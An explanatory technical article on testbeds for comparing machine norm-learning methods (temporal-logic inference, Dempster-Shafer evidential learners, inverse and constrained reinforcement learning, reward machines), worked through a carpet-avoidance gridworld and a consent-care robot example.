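# Testbeds for comparing machine norm-learning methods

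## Norms, three families of norm learner, and the parts of a testbed

A norm learner is a program that infers what is permitted, forbidden or required in some setting. It may infer this from how other agents behave, the penalties they receive, or what people report about the rules. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) gives two reasons for wanting such programs: human norms may be too numerous to program in advance, and they vary between cultures and over time. A testbed for norm learning is an artificial setting where an experimenter sets a norm, hides it from the learner, and checks how much of it the learner recovers.

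Norm-learning methods are hard to compare in one testbed because they take different evidence and return different kinds of output, such as a formula, an interval or a table of numbers. Their builders also had no settled account of human norms to work from. As late as 2019, Malle, Bello and Scheutz, in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, found no solid cognitive or computational model of how people represent, activate and learn norms.

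### Norms, tasks and demonstrations

A norm is a standard that classifies behaviour as permitted, forbidden or required in a context. Deontic logic, the branch of logic concerned with duty and permission, writes O for "obligatory", P for "permitted" and F for "forbidden". Each can be defined in terms of the others, as Alcaraz (2026) explains in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on norm-following agents. Forbidding an act means requiring its omission, and permitting an act means not requiring its omission. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) uses a simpler definition, in which a norm is a function that takes the history of an agent's states and actions and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. This definition suits experiments because an experimenter can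 run the function on any recorded behaviour and count the violations.

Neither definition requires a norm to be moral. The field of normative multi-agent systems studies how rules and expectations shape groups of interacting programs. Its norms need not reflect human values, as *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) points out. For example, a testbed can use a rule about which floor tiles to avoid as a norm.

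Most of the methods below model a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward for each transition. Neither the probabilities nor the rewards depend on earlier states or actions, which is the "Markov" property. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

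A demonstration is a record of the states an observed agent passed through and the actions it took in them. This agent, human or simulated, is the demonstrator. The hidden norm is the one that the experimenter builds into the testbed and withholds from the learner, and it is the ground truth for scoring. Some testbeds also contain sanctions, which are observable responses, such as a penalty or exclusion, to behaviour that a community treats as a violation.

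### A carpet and a detour

In this example, a robot has to cross a room. Five cells lie in a line: the start, a bare cell, a carpeted cell, another bare cell, and the goal. The straight route takes four steps and crosses the carpet. A second route takes six steps. It leaves the line just before the carpet, passes through three bare cells beside the line, and rejoins it just after the carpet. The robot loses one point per step, and nothing else affects its score. The hidden norm forbids stepping on carpet, and every demonstrator takes the six-step route.

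Those two extra steps are the only evidence. An agent that cared only about points would walk straight across, so the detour needs explaining, and the families of norm learner differ in the kind of explanation they can give. No demonstrator ever steps on the carpet and gets scolded for it. Alcaraz, reviewing methods that learn by watching, notes that they may struggle with prohibitions when, as here, everyone complies and there is no violation to see.

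### Logical learners

A logical learner returns an explicit rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, write their candidate rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences. LTL starts from atomic propositions, simple statements that are true or false in each state; a labelling function attaches to every state the set of propositions that are true there. In the example, "carpet" is true in one cell and false in the others. To the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), LTL adds four temporal operators:

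- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step ("always").
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- φ U ψ: ψ holds at some point, and φ holds until then.

The carpet norm is G ¬carpet, or "always not carpet". LTL can also express norms with a memory. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, describe a care robot that should give care only while its patient consents. The first half of their formula is

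G (consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn))

The first half of the formula means that whenever the patient has just given consent, the robot gives care from the next step until the patient withdraws consent. Strictly, this also requires the patient to withdraw consent at some point, because "until" in LTL requires its right-hand side to become true eventually. In the simulation, the signals arrive at random, so a withdrawal always comes eventually. The second half of the formula requires the robot to give no care from a withdrawal until the next consent.

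This kind of learner takes a set of demonstrations and the MDP with its labels as input, and does not use a reward function. Its hypothesis space is the infinite set of formulas that the grammar can build from the available propositions. Two objectives guide the search: the length of the formula, and a measure based on what Kasenberg and Scheutz call violation cost. Violation cost is the smallest discounted number of time steps that must be deleted from a trajectory to make the formula true. A robot that walks straight across is on the carpet at time step 2, counting the start as 0. Deleting that step makes G ¬carpet true, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the violation cost is 0.9², or 0.81. A robot that goes around has a violation cost of zero.

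A low violation cost is not enough, because a formula that is always true also has a cost of zero. The method therefore subtracts the violation cost of an agent that acts at random from that of the demonstrators and looks for formulas where the difference is strongly negative, which favours rules that random behaviour tends to break. In the carpet example, G ¬carpet does well because the demonstrators never violate it and the random agent sometimes does. The difference is zero for "eventually goal" because the random agent satisfies it as well as the demonstrators, since it reaches the goal in such a small room if it has unlimited time.

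Kasenberg and Scheutz search by genetic programming, which varies and recombines candidate formulas over many generations. The search returns the set of formulas that no other candidate beats on both fit and length, and a person or a further procedure still has to choose among them.

### Evidential learners

An evidential learner starts from a list of candidate norms and returns a degree of support for each. The version that matters here uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematics of evidence that Glenn Shafer set out in book form in 1976. It begins with a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. In the carpet case there are two: carpet is forbidden here, or it is not. The evidence fixes a mass function, which distributes a total weight of 1 over the subsets of those possibilities, with nothing on the empty set. Weight on a subset with several members is support that the evidence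 does not divide any further. Two quantities then follow for any subset A:

- Belief in A is the sum of the masses on A and on all subsets of A. It measures the support committed to A.
- Plausibility of A is 1 minus the belief in the complement of A. It measures everything that does not speak against A.

Before any evidence, all the mass is on the pair {forbidden, not forbidden}. Belief in "forbidden" is then 0 and its plausibility is 1, which gives the interval [0, 1]. Suppose, for illustration, that after some demonstrations 0.6 of the mass is on "forbidden", 0.1 is on "not forbidden" and 0.3 is still uncommitted. Belief is now 0.6 and plausibility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the learner returns [0.6, 0.9] for "carpet is forbidden". A single probability of 0.5 may reflect either no evidence or a lot of evenly balanced evidence, whereas intervals distinguish the first case, [0, 1], from the second,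 [0.5, 0.5].

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle attached such intervals to deontic operators in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (2017). Each of their norms has a context, an action or state, and one of the operators "obligatory", "forbidden" or "permissible", with an interval for how far the evidence supports the norm. In their library example, "yelling is forbidden" has [0.9, 1], a confident yes. "Talking is obligatory" has [0, 0.3], which they read as a confident no, and "talking is forbidden" has [0.3, 0.6], which they read as little evidence either way. They call the second interval narrow and the third wide, but both are 0.3 across and differ only in their centres. Anyone scoring such output must decide beforehand how centre and width each count.

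The input also differs from a logical learner's. Sarathy and colleagues use endorsements. Each source of evidence, such as a library visitor or a sign on the wall, supports a norm, rejects it or leaves it open, and carries a weight for its reliability. The hypothesis space is every combination of true and false over the listed norms, so six norms give 2⁶ = 64 possibilities, and the learner cannot propose an unlisted norm. It revises its intervals with each new source and returns one interval per norm.

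An evidential learner needs endorsements as input, so a testbed that gives it demonstrations needs a rule for translating them. Sarathy and colleagues count a visitor who is quiet in the library as endorsing the norm of quiet. The equivalent rule for the carpet would count each detour as an endorsement of "carpet is forbidden". That inference is shakier, because the demonstrator may have had some other reason to go around, and the detour would hardly count as evidence if the straight route were not shorter. Whoever writes the translation rule is therefore making some of the inferences that the learner would otherwise have to make.

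### Reward learners

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds good behaviour. IRL assumes that the observed behaviour is close to optimal for some reward function. The input is a set of demonstrations and an MDP with its reward removed. The hypothesis space consists of numerical functions, which assign a value to each state or transition or put weights on a set of features, and the output is one of these functions.

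In the carpet example, suppose that IRL has already recovered the penalty of one point per step. The detour loses six points and the straight route four, so any penalty above two points on the carpet cell makes the detour better, and the learner might return a reward of −3 there. It might instead return a bonus of 0.8 on each of the three cells beside the carpet, which reduces the detour's loss to 3.6 points and explains the demonstrations equally well without penalising the carpet. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every path is then equally good. Every IRL algorithm needs some principle for choosing among the rewards that fit, and the choice matters later because the bonus doesn't help in a room where the carpet lies somewhere else.

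An IRL reward also mixes the task and the norm in one function. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) separates them, usually by assuming that the task reward is known and inferring only the constraint that the demonstrators obey. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem on a constrained MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with a cost for each state and action and a limit on the expected total cost. If the limit is the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, the constraint is hard and no trajectory may exceed it. If the limit is higher, the constraint is soft and an occasional trajectory may exceed it as long as the average does not.

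ICRL methods typically alternate between planning and comparing the plan with the demonstrations. In the carpet room, the learner first plans with no constraint and gets the four-step route. The demonstrators did not take this route, and the carpet is the only cell on it that they never entered, so the learner marks the carpet as infeasible. It plans again, gets the six-step route, finds that this matches the demonstrations and stops.

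Liu and colleagues call this problem ill-posed because many different constraints can explain the same demonstrations. If the room had an unused corner, a constraint that forbade both the corner and the carpet would fit equally well. One common remedy is to keep only the smallest set of forbidden states and actions needed to explain the behaviour. This would drop the corner, because forbidding it explains no detour. Assuming a known reward causes another problem. If the demonstrators went around the carpet because they enjoy the view from a window on that side, an ICRL method whose known reward only penalises steps will still return a constraint on the carpet that no demonstrator holds.

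A penalty and a constraint that produce the same behaviour in one room can produce different behaviour in the next. Liu and colleagues work through a shortest-path case with this structure, which applies directly here. If the detour grows from six steps to ten, an agent with a carpet penalty of 3 compares 4 + 3 = 7 points with 10 and walks across the carpet, while an agent with a hard constraint still goes around. If the hidden norm is an outright prohibition, only the constraint has generalised correctly. If people set the norm aside when following it becomes too burdensome, the penalty could be the one that generalises correctly.

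The standard formulation also limits what a reward can express, because the reward depends only on the current transition and not on how the agent reached the current state. This limit does not affect the carpet norm, which needs no memory, but it does affect the consent norm unless the designer adds the patient's last signal to the state.

### Explicit rules with odds attached

Some methods combine features of different families. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) takes candidate norms from a small fragment of LTL and scores each one by probability. Agents move through a graph of nodes, and the fragment allows six kinds of norm, which require or forbid a given node in one of three positions: anywhere on the path, immediately after another given node, or anywhere after that node. "Never carpet" is one such norm. The method returns explicit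 rules, as a logical learner would, along with graded support for each, as an evidential learner would.

The score is the odds of the norm against the null hypothesis that there are no norms. Each new observation multiplies those odds by its probability if the norm held, divided by its probability if there were no norms. Every detour around the carpet therefore raises the odds of "never carpet". Cranefield and colleagues use odds instead of probabilities because candidate norms do not exclude one another. At the cell before the carpet, "the carpet must not come next" and "the first cell of the detour must come next" have the same effect on anyone heading for the goal, and both may be in force. Using odds against the same null hypothesis allows each norm to be scored separately. However, the same odds can come from scarce evidence or from evidence that cancels out, a difference that the Dempster-Shafer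 interval preserves.

This method requires at least a rough account of which plans were open to the demonstrators. It can also use sanctions as evidence, which an observer can often recognise before knowing the norm behind them, as when one person shouts at another across a street. The model allows for unnoticed violations, unpunished violations, and punishments unrelated to any norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan later used a related Bayesian approach in a simulated world with several agents, where each learner assumes that the others share a set of norms and updates its probability for each explicit prohibition and obligation.

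Alcaraz's review instead divides the field by the source of the evidence: observing other agents, trial and error, communication with established members of a community, or documents and databases. Sorting by output is more useful for a comparison, because evaluators have to score the output.

### What a testbed has to supply

A testbed for any of these learners has six parts.

| Part | What the experimenter supplies | In the carpet example |
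|---|---|---|
| Environment | States, actions, transition probabilities and a task reward | The cells, the moves between them, one point per step |
| Hidden norm | A test that sorts any behaviour into compliance or violation | No stepping on carpet |
| Demonstrators | Agents with a task and a known degree of compliance | Agents that always go around |
| Evidence shown | Whatever the learner may use: paths, labels, sanctions, reports, the task reward | Six-step paths, with or without the label "carpet" and the step cost |
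| Test situations | Cases that the evidence did not contain | A room with the carpet elsewhere, or with a ten-step detour |
| Score | A measure that applies to every learner | Steps on carpet and total steps in the test rooms |

The fourth row is where a comparison can most easily become unfair. Every learner can be given the same six-step paths, but ICRL also needs the step cost, the method of Cranefield and colleagues needs the available plans, and the evidential learner needs a list of norms to judge. Labels matter as much, because a logical learner given the label "carpet" has most of the vocabulary of the hidden norm before it sees any paths. If it is given only cell coordinates, the best norm it can return is "never the third cell", which is correct in the first room and useless in another. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that norm inference depends on someone supplying the relevant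 propositions, but reply that IRL tends to depend on a set of features in much the same way. Both points are correct, so a testbed should give the two kinds of learner the same descriptions of the world.

The learners' outputs are also hard to score in the same way. An experimenter can check the formula G ¬carpet directly against the hidden norm, but cannot do that with a reward of −3. One solution is to attach a planner to each learner and score what the resulting agent does. If the learner outputs an interval or a probability, the experimenter must also choose a rule for turning it into action. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan describe two such rules. The agent can comply with every norm whose probability exceeds a threshold, or it can draw a set of norms at random according to the probabilities, follow it for a while and draw again. The choice of rule, and of any threshold, affects the score even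 though the method didn't learn either.

Behavioural scores also need reference points. A norm-blind agent pursues the task as if there were no norm, while a norm oracle is given the hidden norm and plans with it. The norm-blind agent takes four steps with one violation in both rooms. The oracle commits no violations, taking six steps in the first room and ten in the room with the long detour. A learner that has learned a carpet penalty of 3 behaves exactly like the oracle in the first room but like the norm-blind agent in the room with the long detour, so it would get a perfect score on a testbed that contained only the first room.

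## An early comparison of norm inference with inverse reinforcement learning

The consent norm quoted earlier comes from an early attempt to compare a logical learner with a reward learner. In 2018 Kasenberg and colleagues argued that an observer who does not know what drives a demonstrator does better to look for a norm than for a reward. They said that IRL cannot represent norms that depend on history, and that norm inference, their name for learning an explicit rule from behaviour, can still give usable results when the demonstrator follows no norm and only maximises a reward. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) had laid the groundwork for this argument by claiming that simple models of behaviour miss the temporal aspects of norms.

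### How the norm learner keeps track of the past

The 2018 comparison uses the search and the violation cost that Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced in 2017. For the carpet norm, computing the violation cost only requires counting the steps on carpet. When a norm depends on past events, the learner also has to keep track of the relevant ones, which it does by translating each candidate formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. This is a finite machine that updates its internal state at each time step based on which propositions are true, and accepts or rejects an infinite run based on which internal states keep recurring. An automaton for the consent norm has to track which signal came last.

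Pairing every environment state with every automaton state gives a larger MDP, called the product MDP. A policy on the product MDP looks only at the current pair, but it can still treat "no signal now, consent came last" differently from "no signal now, withdrawal came last".

The product MDP also lets the agent skip time steps. At each step the agent takes its ordinary action and either keeps the step, so that the automaton reads it, or suspends it, so that the automaton stays where it was. Suspending a step costs 1. The violation cost V of a policy π, starting from environment state s and automaton state q, then satisfies

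V(s, q) = Σₐ π(a | s, q) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · min{ 1 + γV(s′, q), γV(s′, δ(q, L(s′))) }

Here P is the transition probability, γ the discount factor, L(s′) the set of propositions true in s′, and δ the automaton's next state. The left-hand term in the braces is the cost of skipping the new state, and the right-hand term is the cost of keeping it. Pairs from which the automaton can never reach acceptance get the maximum cost, 1/(1 − γ). Without that rule, every formula would have a cost of zero, because the agent could keep every step without penalty.

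Recorded demonstrations are finite and do not show automaton states. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore find the lowest-cost sequence of automaton states that fits each recording, note which actions the demonstrator took in each pair of environment and automaton states, and compute the cost of a policy that chooses at random among those actions. They also tried a version that looks only at the states visited, but it did badly when outcomes depended on chance. In one test, an agent keeps trying to reach a good state but succeeds only 1% of the time. The state-based version returned the contradiction "always false" in 18 of 20 runs, while the action-based version found the planted rule, "always good", in all 20. The 2018 comparison also scores a policy built from the demonstrations.

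The search over formulas is slow. Kasenberg and Scheutz ran a genetic algorithm with 100 candidate formulas for 50 generations and allowed only formulas that begin with "always". The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. In a cleaning task with 77 states, the search took about nine hours on average and never returned the planted five-symbol rule. It returned shorter rules, such as "the room is always eventually clean". Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that these shorter rules describe the behaviour better because they produce identical trajectories. They also concede that IRL might easily recover suitable rewards in both test domains, and do so faster.

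### The consent domain

In the consent domain, a robot should give a patient care if and only if the patient's last signal was consent. The state consists of three propositions: careGiven, which records whether the robot gave care at the previous step, consentGiven, and consentWithdrawn. Consent and withdrawal cannot be signalled at the same step, so there are six states. The robot has two actions, care and no care. At each step, each signal arrives with probability 0.1, and the patient's wish never changes without a signal.

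In each of 500 trials, a planner given the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. A standard IRL implementation, with each of the six states as its own feature, inferred a reward from these demonstrations. The resulting policy then ran for another 30 episodes of 30 steps. In every trial, it chose the wrong action on 30% to 70% of the steps. Kasenberg and colleagues attribute these errors to a lack of memory, because a policy that maximises an IRL reward depends only on the current state, while the right action depends on the last signal, which the state shows only when it arrives.

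They did not run norm inference in this domain. They wrote that it could find the norm in principle but would take a long time. By Kasenberg and Scheutz's measure of length, the consent formula has 15 symbols, three times as many as the cleaning rule that their search failed to return.

### The grid

The other domain reversed the roles, with a demonstrator that maximised a reward as it moved around a 4×4 grid. Kasenberg and colleagues drew each cell's reward separately from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in one of the other three directions otherwise, and an agent that hit a wall stayed where it was. In each of 50 trials, the norm learner received 30 demonstrations of 30 steps and had one proposition for each cell. A planner then ran 30 episodes following each formula that the search returned.

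With many of the recovered norms, the planner earned close to the demonstrator's average reward. One likely reason is that the best policy on such a small grid is often to go to a cell with a high reward and stay there. If the cell is on the edge, as 12 of the 16 are, the agent can stay by pushing against a wall. The norm "always be in that cell" expresses this policy in two symbols. Kasenberg and colleagues plot the norm-following agents against the demonstrator but show no agent that moves at random, so it is hard to tell how much of that reward the planner would have earned with a poor norm.

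They did not run IRL on the grid either, and accepted "without argument" that it works for reward-driven demonstrators. The two experiments therefore tested two of the four possible combinations.

| | Demonstrator follows the consent norm | Demonstrator maximises a reward on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| IRL | Wrong on 30–70% of steps | Not run |
| Norm inference | Not run | Reward often close to the demonstrator's |

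Neither domain has results for both methods, and one experiment counts wrong actions while the other adds up reward. The 2018 results support a claim about each method separately, but they do not show that one method beats the other on any task.

### Does the consent domain need memory?

The following independent check of the domain, as Kasenberg and colleagues published it, suggests that the IRL result may have a different cause from the one they give.

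A memoryless policy can obey the norm, because the published state includes careGiven, which records the robot's last action. One such policy is "obey a signal when there is one, and otherwise repeat the last action", which depends only on the current state. When consent arrives, the robot gives care. This makes careGiven true at the next step, so the robot keeps giving care until a withdrawal arrives. The policy complies at every step after the first signal, and the formula requires nothing before then. IRL produces memoryless policies, but this alone cannot explain the errors.

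The form of the reward can explain these results. With one feature per state, the inferred reward assigns a number to each of the six states. The robot's action affects only the next value of careGiven, and the next signal has the same probabilities whatever the current state and action. To choose an action, the robot compares the expected future reward if careGiven is true at the next step with the expected reward if it is false. That comparison does not depend on the current state, so the best action is the same in all six states. A robot that maximises such a reward always gives care or never does, unless the two options tie.

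This matches the published numbers fairly well. If the steps before the first signal count as steps without consent, a robot that never gives care is wrong on about 42% of steps on average, and one that always gives care is wrong on about 58%. Because the signals are randomly timed, these error rates vary between trials with a standard deviation of just under five percentage points. Over 500 trials, they would then range from about 30% to about 70%.

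Either of two changes would allow IRL to represent the right behaviour. One is to let the reward depend on the action as well as the state. A reward of one point for following the "obey or repeat" rule in each of the six states makes compliance the best policy. Kasenberg and colleagues define rewards on whole transitions at the start of their paper, so their choice of features excluded such a reward. The other change is to add the last signal to the state and keep the reward on states alone, with one point whenever careGiven matches that signal. Compliance is again the best policy, because the patient's wish stays the same between steps with probability 0.9. Since changing the reward alone would be enough, the experiment does not show that IRL failed for lack of memory.

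The memory problem would be real if the state did not contain careGiven. About 80% of steps carry no signal, and on half of those the last signal was consent. A memoryless policy would then be wrong on at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of steps in the long run, however its reward was defined. But removing careGiven would make the task harder for the logical learner, because its formulas can only mention what the state labels record. It may be simpler to let attempts at care fail at random. A robot that repeats whatever careGiven shows would stop after the first failure, while one that remembers the patient's consent would try again.

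### "Add it to the state"

Kasenberg and colleagues expected defenders of IRL to answer that the designer could add the patient's current wish to the state. They agree that this works in the consent domain, but reply that neither the agent nor its designers know in advance which parts of the past an unknown norm depends on. They argue that a designer who can pick out the right part practically knows the norm already. If the designer stores the entire past instead, every trajectory becomes a separate state, and the agent never visits the same state twice.

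The remaining methods learn what to remember along with the norm. Kasenberg and colleagues point out that the automaton does this, since it stores exactly the history its formula needs. They allow that other methods could do the same, perhaps with the hidden states of a recurrent neural network, but with some loss of interpretability.

The reply is stronger for open-ended settings than for testbeds. A testbed designer can store the last value of every signal without knowing which signal matters or how an agent should respond to it. In the consent domain, for example, storing the last signal doesn't settle whether care should follow consent or withdrawal. But this approach works only for norms that depend on the latest value of each signal. Once the order of several events matters, the number of possible features grows very quickly, because n events can occur in n! orders.

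### Reward learners that infer their own memory

Later work has pursued the approach that Kasenberg and colleagues left open, mostly with reward machines. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that moves between nodes as labelled events occur and outputs a reward at each move. For the consent norm, one node could stand for "care wanted" and another for "care not wanted". The reward depends on history only through the current node, so pairing nodes with environment states gives an ordinary MDP again.

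Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer reward machines from an expert's behaviour alone. They score each candidate machine by how probable it makes the expert's actions, with a preference for simple machines. In a gridworld where an expert that gets wet has to dry off before it recharges, their learner earned the same average reward as the expert, 1.0. In two coffee-delivery gridworlds it earned more, 0.68 against 0.55 and 2.0 against 1.37, because the experts acted with some noise and the learner did not. Topper and colleagues gave the learner the labels, the possible reward values and the number of nodes. The number of nodes reflects how much memory the task needs, which is part of what Kasenberg and colleagues doubted designers would know. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) notes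 that the method also has no guarantee that the data will single out the right machine.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, prove a guarantee of this kind under strong assumptions. Their learner is given the probability that the expert takes each action after every sequence of labels up to a certain length. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes of the reward machine. A solver then searches for the smallest machine that separates all such pairs. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S|u² are long enough to recover a machine that leads to the same behaviour as the true one, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. For a patrol task with 16 cells and four nodes, the bound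 is 256 steps, but histories of six steps were enough in practice.

Designers can also compare histories to check quickly whether a testbed needs memory. They look for two histories that end in the same state but lead the demonstrator to act differently. In the consent domain, a demonstrator that always complies produces no such pair after the first signal.

An example in the 2025 paper shows how hard it can be to recover a prohibition. A robot has to stack blocks in one configuration and then another without passing through a third, forbidden one. Once it has either succeeded or broken the rule, nothing it does changes its reward, so it acts at random either way and its later behaviour does not show which happened. More than 1,000 machines fitted the behaviour when Shehab and colleagues allowed four nodes, and when they allowed three, the solver found a machine smaller than the true one.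 Their experts also act partly at random by design, so the data include what an expert does after breaking a rule, which data from people who always comply would not.

The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), adds a robotic arm and data from experiments with mice. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also removes the need for the labels. This is relevant to the other weakness that Kasenberg and colleagues conceded, their reliance on a ready-made set of propositions. In a 4×4 warehouse, a robot fetches and delivers goods while avoiding four danger cells. The learner correctly separated the pickup, drop-off and danger cells from the rest, and its 12 solutions differed only in the names of the nodes and labels.

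The search takes more computation without the labels. On the patrol task, histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million pairs that the solver had to keep apart. A version that picks the most informative histories needed only 292,000 pairs and cut the running time from about two hours to one. Shehab and colleagues assume that the learner knows the expert's action probabilities exactly, and they leave open how well the method works with a limited number of demonstrations.

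*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) stays closer to the 2018 method but learns constraints instead of a complete specification. A genetic search proposes temporal-logic constraints, and a reinforcement learner finds the policy that maximizes task reward under them. Cho and colleagues report that it outperformed existing methods on four tasks with temporal constraints, and they transferred what it learned to a real robot inserting a peg into a shallow hole.

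Behaviour can also seem to depend on history because the demonstrator knows something the learner does not. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a navigation task in which a hidden context, drawn once per episode, determines two turns. To a learner that cannot see the context, the second turn seems to depend on the first. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) instead gives the demonstrator a hidden intention that can change at any step, with a separate reward for each intention. The patient's wish in the consent domain would fit this description, with one reward for when the patient wants care and another for when they do not.

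Neither Topper and colleagues nor Shehab and colleagues tested their methods on the consent domain or compared them with the norm-inference search, so their results do not fill the gaps in the 2018 comparison.

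## Choosing a hidden norm and a gridworld that can reveal it

Demonstrations can teach a norm only if demonstrators who obey it behave differently from agents who ignore it. A designer therefore has to choose the norm and the environment together. Gridworlds, in which an agent moves between the cells of a small map, are convenient for this because a planner can compute the best route with and without the norm. The designer decides what the norm depends on and what the learner can see, then checks that compliance changes the route.

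### What the norm depends on

A norm about a place, such as the carpet norm, depends only on where the agent is. A norm about an action, such as "never move diagonally", requires recordings of actions as well as positions, because when a move fails at random, positions alone do not show what the agent attempted. A norm about history, such as "do not recharge while wet", requires labels for the earlier events. A norm about other agents, such as "do not walk between two people who are talking", requires the positions of those people in every state. The people also have to move around, because if they always stand in the same spot, the demonstrations fit "avoid that spot" equally well.

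One grid can include norms from several of these classes. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) describes each transition with 92 features: 81 for the cells, eight for the possible moves and three for the colour of a cell (blue, green or none). A penalty on one feature creates a norm about a place, an action or a colour. These features cannot express a norm about history or about other agents.

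### What the learner can see

The designer should give the learner some propositions or features that are irrelevant to the norm, as well as those the norm needs. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses a gridworld with four colours of tile: red for lava, blue for water, brown for drying off and yellow for recharging. The robot already knew that it had to reach a yellow tile and avoid red ones. The hidden norm was that a robot that has stepped in water must dry off before it recharges.

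A small grammar over the four colours produced 930 candidate norms, including odd ones like "be wet before entering lava". From five demonstrations, the search returned exactly the hidden norm in about 95 seconds. Under this norm, if the robot is on a yellow tile and has ever touched water, it must not have touched water since it last dried off. With 930 candidates, the search was unlikely to find this norm by luck.

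Irrelevant labels test a learner only if they don't always appear on the same cells as the relevant one. If the only carpeted cell is also the only red cell, "never red" and "never carpet" fit every possible demonstration equally well. Some red cells should be uncarpeted, some carpeted cells should be another colour, and demonstrators should have reasons to cross both kinds.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also show how a learned reward can fail in such a grid. They removed the water and drying tiles and used a standard IRL method to learn a reward from the demonstrations. An agent with this reward recharged without touching lava. After they removed one recharging tile, the path with the highest discounted reward led through lava. But the comparison is uneven, because they programmed the rule against lava into the specification learner and left the reward learner to infer it.

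### How much evidence a detour provides

In the carpet room, the designer can calculate what each demonstration is worth. Suppose that a low wall separates the carpet from the cell beside it, so that a demonstrator has only two routes, and that the route avoiding the carpet is d steps longer. Suppose also that demonstrators choose a route with probability proportional to exp(−length). The length of the shorter route cancels out, and a demonstrator who follows no norm takes the detour with probability

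e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d)) = 1 / (1 + e^d)

Under a strict prohibition, the probability of a detour is 1, so one observed detour favours the prohibition over no norm by a factor of 1 + e^d. The factors from independent demonstrations multiply. The formula also works when d is negative, meaning that the carpet lies on the longer route.

| Extra steps needed to avoid the carpet (d) | Chance of avoiding it without a norm | Factor per demonstration | Demonstrations for a factor of 1,000 |
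|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25% | 404 | 2 |
| 2 | 12% | 8.4 | 4 |
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 10 |
| −2 | 88% | 1.14 | 55 |
| −6 | 99.75% | 1.0025 | about 2,800 |

The original room has d = 2, and the room with the ten-step detour has d = 6. In the last row, almost nobody would enter the carpeted cell anyway, so about 860 demonstrations provide only as much evidence as a single detour in the original room.

A long detour also helps distinguish a prohibition from a penalty. A demonstrator with a carpet penalty of 3 takes the two-step detour 73% of the time, so seeing that detour favours a strict prohibition over the penalty by a factor of only 1.4. The same demonstrator takes the six-step detour less than 5% of the time, so seeing it raises the factor to 21.

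These numbers depend on how strongly demonstrators prefer shorter paths. If they choose a path with probability proportional to exp(−0.1 × length), a two-step detour gives a factor of only 2.2. The designer should use the demonstrators' actual choice rule, or run copies of them that don't know the norm and measure the share of runs that avoid the carpet. The factor is 1 divided by that share.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a difference in behaviour by using test episodes in which a norm-blind agent taking a shortest path must violate the norm.

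### Open grids and cells nobody visits

In an open grid, avoiding a single cell often adds no steps. An agent that can move diagonally has 70 shortest routes to a goal eight columns across and four rows up, and most cells lie on only some of them. If an agent unaware of the norm would cross the forbidden cell on 10% of its runs, each run that misses the cell favors the norm by a factor of 1.11. Over a hundred such runs, these factors multiply to about 38,000, but only if the demonstrator chooses afresh among the shortest routes each time, because a planner that always breaks ties the same way would repeat one route a hundred times.

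Glazier and colleagues use this open kind of grid. A straight step subtracts 4 points, a diagonal step subtracts about 5.7, and reaching the goal adds 10. Actions fail 10% of the time, producing a random move instead. For the tests on soft constraints, they generated random grids, each with a start and a goal at least eight moves apart, six blue cells, six green cells and six constrained cells, and set all penalties to 50 points. They gave the learner the task reward, and it inferred the penalties from 100 demonstrations. They repeated this with ten sets of demonstrations.

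Both kinds of error fell sharply as the number of demonstrations grew. The method almost never added a constraint that did not exist, and rarely underestimated the probability of one that did. However, these penalties were easy to detect. Going around an isolated cell on a straight path replaces two straight steps with two diagonal ones, which loses about 3.3 points. Since the penalty is 15 times as large, demonstrators treat it almost as a prohibition, and a penalty of 20 would produce nearly the same routes. A test of whether a learner can recover the size of a penalty needs some detours that lose about as many points as the penalty.

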